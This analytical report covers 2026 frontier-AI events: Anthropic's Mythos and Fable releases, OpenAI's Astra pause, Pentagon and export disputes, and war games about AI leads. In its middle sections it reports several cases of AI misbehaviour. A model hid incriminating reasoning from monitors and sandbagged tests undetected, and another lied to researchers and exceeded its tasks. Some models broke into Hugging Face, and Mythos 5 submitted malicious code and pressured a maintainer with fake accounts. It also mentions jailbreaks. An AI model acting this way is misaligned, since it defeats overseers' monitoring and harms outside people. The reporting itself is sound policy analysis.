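In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Many of these reports were recent, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

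In the same report, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the chosen users. Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

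That may be true, since Anthropic had said in May that it hoped to have far stronger safeguards "in the near future". The new safeguards were not strong enough for the US government, which soon suspended both models after learning of a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been waiting for the world to repair its software, nine weeks was too short. But a longer wait would have achieved less than it seems, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale.

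Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help for anyone building a frontier model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's plan to make the model less useful to them without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It then dropped the secrecy, and Fable 5 now openly hands such requests to Opus 4.8. This restriction protects an AI lead more directly than any other in this section. Anthropic's argument would justify withholding help from careless developers, but the limit also applied to careful ones, and Anthropic kept using its own models to build new ones.

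### OpenAI's pause and a cancelled release

In August the two companies reversed positions. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model has this ability if it can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expanded its tests and stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it announced a pause in some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

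OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first it limited the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. In April, Anthropic had been the more cautious company, while OpenAI had sold a comparable model to everyone. A firm's caution seems to depend a good deal on whether its newest model has just alarmed it and on what its rival is selling at the time.

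OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting limits and resisting jailbreaks. However, OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was also better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of it. When researchers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection. OpenAI released it anyway and extended its monitoring to all outside work in which the model uses tools. This is hard to call reckless in the sense used here, because the company had found the danger, published it and partly dealt with it, but customers were using the model before anyone had solved the problem.

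On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to work much better without human help. Gangwar (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model had tried to deceive researchers in tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

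OpenAI showed real restraint in giving up a nearly finished product while it was preparing to sell shares and its rival was making progress. But it also had an ordinary business reason to cancel, because customers do not want an assistant that lies to them and opens applications without permission. A model that served its customers perfectly but endangered everyone else would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

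### Kimi: taking the ability out

The Chinese company Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

On 4 November Moonshot published the model's weights. After that it could not screen requests, monitor users or withdraw the model, so the main protection left was that the model had never learned certain things. That protection is incomplete, because someone with the right data could train the model on what it lacks. Moonshot withheld a little ability from everyone, including defenders, while Anthropic had withheld a great deal from most people for nine weeks. Despite the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro still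 led the open-weight models a month later on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods. According to the two companies, the public faces no immediate threat, and the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

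Outsiders have confirmed part of this. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, said the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. So far, then, the company has consistently published findings that could not yet hurt anyone and withheld those that might.

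The secret may not last. If two companies found such weaknesses independently at about the same time, a third could follow within months, whereas IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from outsiders for about sixteen years. In the meantime, people who know which algorithms are weak can replace those first, while everyone else has to guess or replace everything. The US government, which also gathers foreign intelligence, could use the same knowledge to read traffic that other countries still think is safe. The companies were probably right to warn a government before the public, but by choosing the US government they gave the US a small AI lead of its own.

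### Using a model before anyone else has it

These restrictions applied mainly to outsiders. Anthropic gave its own staff wide access to an early Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model and 105 days before the public got Fable 5. According to Anthropic's risk report, staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. If the length of software tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate given in AISI's report, a 105-day gap means that insiders had a model able to handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public's could.

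The unreleased model put its developer much further ahead of its customers than of its rivals, which have internal models too. Comparing one company's unreleased model with another's public one exaggerates the first company's lead. OpenAI also had GPT-4 for months before the public did, finishing its training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023. Unlike GPT-4 then, an unreleased model can now do much of the work of building the next one.

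Before that first internal release, Anthropic's staff spent 24 hours checking whether Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before internal use. The public's wait after the announcement lasted 63 days. Employees are less likely than strangers to misuse a model on purpose, but the models they use have far more access to the company's systems. Anthropic later reported that models had, on rare occasions, clearly broken their instructions and seemed to hide it. It also acknowledged finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do.

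Before Astra's release, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI could have judged whether that model was safe, because they didn't know it existed. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it, and encrypts saved copies.

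OpenAI's decision in August to stop some internal work deserves more weight than most delayed launches because the company gave up research time as well as sales. But OpenAI has not said how much work it stopped, so it may have given up little.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They did not propose that their own employers stop first. In September Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call.

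Amodei's second essay, in November, proposes a law that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took a day. If the proposed wait had applied from 24 February, Anthropic could not have used the model to help build its successor until some time between 25 April and 25 May.

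David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit. Evaluators and risk reports cost roughly the same for a company of any size, so they burden small companies most, and a company that has helped write the rules knows how to meet them. Anthropic already accepts evaluators, so that part of the law would require little change from it.

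The waiting period is harder to explain this way. Suppose the leader's new model would double its research speed, while a follower's new model would add only 20%. If both must wait three months before using them, the leader loses three months of extra progress and the follower loses about 18 days, so the leader's advantage shrinks by roughly two and a half months. A company that wanted to lock in its lead would not choose such a rule unless it expected to be the follower or thought nobody would enforce it. The obvious gap is that an American law would slow foreign developers only if their governments joined in.

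### Five motives for holding back

Outsiders have given five explanations for this kind of restraint, all of which can be partly true of the same decision. Mythos Preview is the case with the most evidence.

| Motive | What would point to it | What happened with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The company keeps waiting after a rival sells a similar model | Anthropic waited about 40 days more, but released before most reported open-source flaws had fixes |
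| Liability | Limits follow legal exposure more closely than danger | Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, which fits care equally well |
| Scarce computing power | Harmless uses face the same limits, and release follows new chips | The public could not use the model even for harmless work |
| Marketing | The company's claims go beyond what independent testers find | AISI confirmed the ability, but found only a small lead over GPT-5.5 |
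| A head start for partners | Partners use the model in what they sell | Several partners sell security products, and some invest in Anthropic |

Simon Willison accepted the first explanation on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle" and compares the episode to GPT-2. The announcement was certainly good publicity, but that does not mean the danger was false. The comparison is also unfair in one respect, because the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 were guesses, whereas Mythos Preview's partners were repairing real flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude had helped it find.

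A shortage of computing power is the most serious rival explanation. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this suspicion grew as Anthropic's services became unreliable, and that the company says its motive was purely safety. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 launched nine weeks later at $10 and $50, a 60% cut. Anthropic may therefore have been waiting until it could serve a similar model more cheaply, as well as for safeguards. The $100 million of free use it offered partners is little evidence against this, since that is about 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue. But if Anthropic had merely lacked chips, it could have charged more or rationed access without telling the public that its product was dangerous.

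Access to Mythos Preview gave companies a head start, whether or not anyone intended it. A security firm with the model could find flaws for its customers that a competitor without it would miss. But Anthropic included Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, so it seems unlikely that it was trying to favour friends. Liability is the hardest motive to detect, because a company worried about lawsuits would restrict the same things as one worried about victims.

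Stratechery argues that trying to separate Anthropic's motives misunderstands the company, because its leaders sincerely believe in the danger and their responses to it keep turning out to be good for business. If so, cases where safety and profit agree reveal almost nothing about motives, and cases where they conflict are more useful. Google faced such a conflict in 2022, and its caution gave way within four months. OpenAI's internal pause may be another example.

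Several records would help explain Anthropic's release decisions for Mythos Preview: how many idle chips it had in April, when its safety staff judged the new filters ready, what the partners' contracts allowed, and whether a launch date was set before the safety tests were finished. Companies could also make their motives easier to judge in future by publishing their release conditions in advance. Anthropic might have promised, for example, to sell the model once outside testers had tried for 200 hours to break its safeguards and failed. After such a promise, a company would have to explain any further delay, including one caused by a chip shortage or a wish for more publicity, and it would publicly break its word if it released the model early.

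## What governments have done with advanced AI

In early 2026, Anthropic kept two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. In June, an export order led Anthropic to switch off its best models for everyone. Both disputes left a public record of how a security state treats advanced AI that it does not build itself.

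### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human control. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

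In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI can do with information about Americans when they wrote the existing laws. If he was right about the law, limiting Claude to lawful uses would have ruled out very little surveillance. The Pentagon also writes its own rules on autonomous weapons, so it could have loosened them later.

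The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have any say over its operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack, but the military would have needed to call only about the two forbidden uses. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

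On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

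Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

The officials gave different reasons for these orders. Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company that was endangering troops. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave a technical reason in a memo, which was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here", though someone who expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating.

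### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
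| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Lin also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government is likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington judges disagreed about the motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that under the 2018 law a supplier can be a risk even if its intentions are good.

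The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that a model does not change after delivery and that Anthropic cannot access it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, replied that the military cannot use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version in training. Both points are correct, but Katsas's matters more for an AI lead, because a military that stopped getting new models would soon fall behind. But his argument applies to every other supplier too, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

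The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

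On recklessness, the dispute is evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. Lin's account gives no sign that the military had used Claude for either forbidden purpose. Still, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and insisted on removing the limits anyway, which fits his January instruction to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and says the resulting designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is one of the clearest cases of a firm giving up money for safety, although refusing probably also helped its reputation with staff and customers. The refusal did little to restrain the state, because a state that buys AI needs only one willing supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal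 with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

### The order to cut off foreigners

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national access to them, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the US. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export wherever that person is, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to keep providing access. It could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

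Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a jailbreak in which Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

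Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that Lutnick's letter lacked specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally. It argued that recalling a model for such a narrow fault would stop all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to do so through a transparent legal process. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all could write the same exploit code.

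On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. This exemption did not cover Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on future models. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more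 often.

### Safety brake, export control or punishment

A jailbreak prompted the order and a better filter helped to end it, so it looks like a safety measure. But GPT-5.5 and the other models that could write the same code stayed on sale. That comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests, though CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities Amazon described were not new. Officials may have worried less about that one technique than about what the next jailbreak would make possible. That concern would have been reasonable, but they did not explain it publicly.

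Viewing the order as an export control better explains who lost access and who got it back first. American organisations that run critical infrastructure regained access before foreign customers. The order's breadth is harder to explain, since it cut off Britons and Canadians along with Russians. It also fits badly with the rest of US policy. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, complained on LinkedIn that the same bureau lets companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

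*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the government's action as another attempt to punish Anthropic. Several of Trump's advisers had attacked the company publicly, and Amodei had refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company for describing its product as a munition until the government believed it.

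The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that officials were not acting only to punish Anthropic. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so, though Altman called the process less than optimal. Anthropic had also received a request before it received an order, and the main difference was that it refused. This suggests that officials were frightened of the models' hacking ability and used the quickest legal tool they had, though hostility may have made them more willing to use it on Anthropic.

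The order is only weak evidence that a security state would hold back for safety, because the government gave up little, while Anthropic lost sales and some research time. Stronger evidence would be a state switching off a model its own forces relied on. The order did restrict internal deployment, which governments rarely do, but it did so by nationality, and an American employee with the same access could have done just as much damage.

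The episode suggests that a state with an AI lead may not share it reliably. Foreign customers lost a service overnight because of a danger that their governments had no chance to assess. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Washington hopes that other countries will adopt American AI, but the order gave them a reason not to depend on it.

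### War, spying and cyberattacks

The Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to an April court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. These seem to have included the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Press reports in the court record say that Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir what part its own technology had played. Michael later cited such questions as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

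The US military has also confirmed using AI in the war with Iran, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The protection this gives depends on how long each person has to decide. An officer who had to approve 300 AI-suggested targets in an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each. Without the real figures, outsiders cannot tell whether people review the AI's suggestions carefully or approve them automatically.

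The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Financial Times later reported that the agency was using the model to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's private partners could use it only for defence. An agency that attacks through a software flaw has a reason not to report it, because the attack stops working once someone fixes the flaw. A spy agency could therefore leave everyone's software vulnerable while using the same AI that a company could use to make it safer.

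The state made an exception to its own ban on Anthropic when the NSA used the company's strongest model in secret operations, because the model was useful enough. This also casts doubt on the official reasons for the ban. If the NSA trusted the model in those operations, the government as a whole can't have thought that Anthropic was likely to sabotage it.

### Government testers

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards. Before Fable 5 came out, AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak like the one AISI had developed for GPT-5.5.

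CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department acted because of a weakness in safeguards that its own experts considered strong. Lutnick may have had intelligence that the testers did not, or he may have acted before anyone had asked them.

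Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models, as well as computing power for tests. Both would help testers find faults sooner. But an agency that relies on a company for computing power may find it awkward to criticise it, much as some regulators have been too close to the industries they supervised. Neither institute can stop a release by itself.

Testing can also cause accidents. In July, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in October that no harm had resulted. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI had good reason to remove the safeguards, since it wanted to find out how the model would behave, but this didn't justify leaving the model connected to other people's systems. AISI deserves credit for publishing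 an investigation within about three months, since military laboratories have sometimes concealed accidents for decades.

### A warning about encryption

On 2 December, three days before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption standards, according to The Record.

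The government therefore used its early knowledge to protect its own networks, and shared it with at least one ally, Britain. Keeping the details from everyone else is defensible for now, because naming the weak algorithms would show attackers where to look. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may be in no hurry for other countries to replace them. Its motive will be clearer once the sensitive American networks have replaced theirs. If the NSA then helps other countries identify the weak algorithms, it probably delayed mainly to protect those networks. If it stays silent for years, as it did about differential cryptanalysis, it more likely delayed to gather intelligence.

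### Accusations of copying

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which copies a model's abilities, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

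People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In a November Reuters report, an unnamed US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese developers are six months behind and would be ten months behind without distillation, blocking it completely would add four months to the American lead. If they would be only seven months behind without it, blocking it would add one month. Either gain would require blocking all the resellers and false accounts through which they might get access.

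The agencies were using state power to protect private companies' lead. Those companies benefit from the accusation, as do officials who want tighter controls, so the claim about its importance needs better evidence than the word of one unnamed official. The accusation also makes it harder for American companies to share their best models abroad, because any answer they sell to a foreign customer could help train a rival.

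### Chinese conduct

Evidence about the Chinese government's use of advanced AI comes mostly from procurement records and foreign accusations. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found military tenders and patents that referred to DeepSeek's models, and the state arms maker Norinco had used one in a vehicle it displayed at a trade show. The tenders show what officers want to buy, and the display doesn't prove that the vehicle works as a weapon. Still, China's armed forces seem to be adapting commercial models for military use, as the Pentagon does.

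In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state had sponsored them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. The company published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check who was responsible. If Anthropic was right, China was already using an American model for spying by September 2025, when the company detected the campaign. That was about nine months before Lutnick gave the fear of such spying as his reason for the June order.

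China has had a more established procedure than the US for keeping a model off the market. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit many AI services for a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. Officials check for forbidden political content as well as danger, so a refusal would not necessarily reflect concern about safety. The rules exempt AI that a developer does not offer to the public, including AI used internally or by the military.

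The Chinese state has let companies publish the weights of strong models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but it has been more protective of people. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the US, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A government that expected to stay behind would have less reason to worry about its researchers revealing secrets.

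### A short and mostly American record

Nearly all of these events took place within about a year, most of them under one American president and most involving Anthropic. A different president might have settled the contract dispute quietly, or a less stubborn company might have signed the contract. No coalition has faced a comparable decision. The closest case is the American briefing to Britain about encryption, but that was one state choosing what to tell another.

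The public record also contains more about conflicts than about agreements. Michael's emails and the details of the February meeting became public because Anthropic sued. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" would have had no reason to sue, and the public might never learn what the military did with its models. A company in China would be very unlikely to sue the defence ministry.

Intelligence agencies can classify their most important uses of AI, including any models they have built or modified themselves. The reports about the NSA and Mythos concern a model whose existence was already public. If an agency had a better, unannounced model, outsiders would be unlikely to know, and the state would look more restrained than it was.

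## War games and surveys about hypothetical AI leads

No firm, state or coalition has yet held an AI lead so large that it could ignore its rivals, so researchers ask people to imagine one. Some run war games in which players act as presidents and chief executives, and others pay volunteers to race each other in experiments. Pollsters and forecasters ask people whom they trust with advanced AI or who they expect will control it.

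### Games with companies and governments

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players act as leaders of the US and Chinese governments or as executives of companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu while AI advances. The people who run the game have published lessons from 43 sessions, which took almost 200 hours over four years.

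Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the results support a common fear, that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe AI. Players also repeatedly reached international agreements, but they had trouble making them last, and a theft or an unexpected crisis could upset the balance. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they are a better guide to what can happen than to how often players would cooperate, nationalize a company or cut safety. Someone who has watched 43 games will have seen agreements fail in ways that a formula would leave out. But if a game's rules make precautions slow a company down, players who want to win will skip them, and the result adds little to race models that make the same assumption.

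The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has run a similar game more than 30 times. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the project's *About Us* page. The game begins in an imagined April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention, and the leading company ends up with the power.

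That last outcome casts some doubt on Forethought and Christiano's expectation that a government would take over a company before it becomes too powerful, because a government can do so only if it notices in time. Unlike the players, real presidents have intelligence agencies to warn them, but they also have much more than AI to deal with.

Some of these results are due to the starting position, because a narrow lead and a stolen model encourage sabotage. A game that began with a long lead and good security might go differently. The group also used earlier rounds of the game when it wrote the scenario, so the games are not independent evidence that the scenario is realistic.

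Players have tried versions with more cautious governments. In one, an unusually competent and worried US administration leads an agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In another, China is the competent and worried power, and will accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. One player thought China's team could have been bolder and pressed for a deal early. These versions can show what a cautious state might achieve, but the players were cautious because they were instructed to be. Neither Intelligence Rising nor the standard AI Futures game begins with a coalition in the lead, so they offer little evidence about how a coalition would behave.

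### Advising an imaginary president

In RAND's exercises, players act as senior officials in a single government and recommend what the president should do in a crisis. A typical session lasts two hours. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven, who works on the series. That is about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations.

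The scenario closest to an AI lead is Two Moonshots, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes after six sessions. US intelligence first reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

Players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding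 with China.

The sessions therefore suggest that a security state's caution is not fixed and may depend on which advisers convince the president. Those advisers would be arguing about facts that nobody in the room could check. Players had to decide whether the company really had AGI and whether China could meet its deadline, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Until it can, an owner of advanced AI can influence the government's decision by how it describes its product.

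Players in Two Moonshots often wanted to help US companies by investing in them and relaxing energy regulations. They also discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. A state that did this would strengthen a private lead before deciding who should control the result.

Six sessions can show that both views have supporters among people likely to advise a government, but not which view would prevail. The scenario also starts with a rival about to catch up, so it cannot show what officials would do with a comfortable lead.

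Most of RAND's other published scenarios concern different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a cyberattack by rogue AI. A later report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions in which 119 people dealt with the accidental release of a virus that AI had designed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals then misused. The European setting is a useful addition because a government that has paid for a model has a reason to play down its faults.

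Companies and civil society have had a smaller role in the series. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises and on interviews to examine what these groups could do. It concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, partly because private firms do most of the frontier research.

### A race for two pounds

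Experiments are less realistic but give researchers more control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and told each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

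A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

risk of setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table sets what players could expect to earn from two simple strategies, over the average race of nine rounds, beside what 338 people did after the first round:

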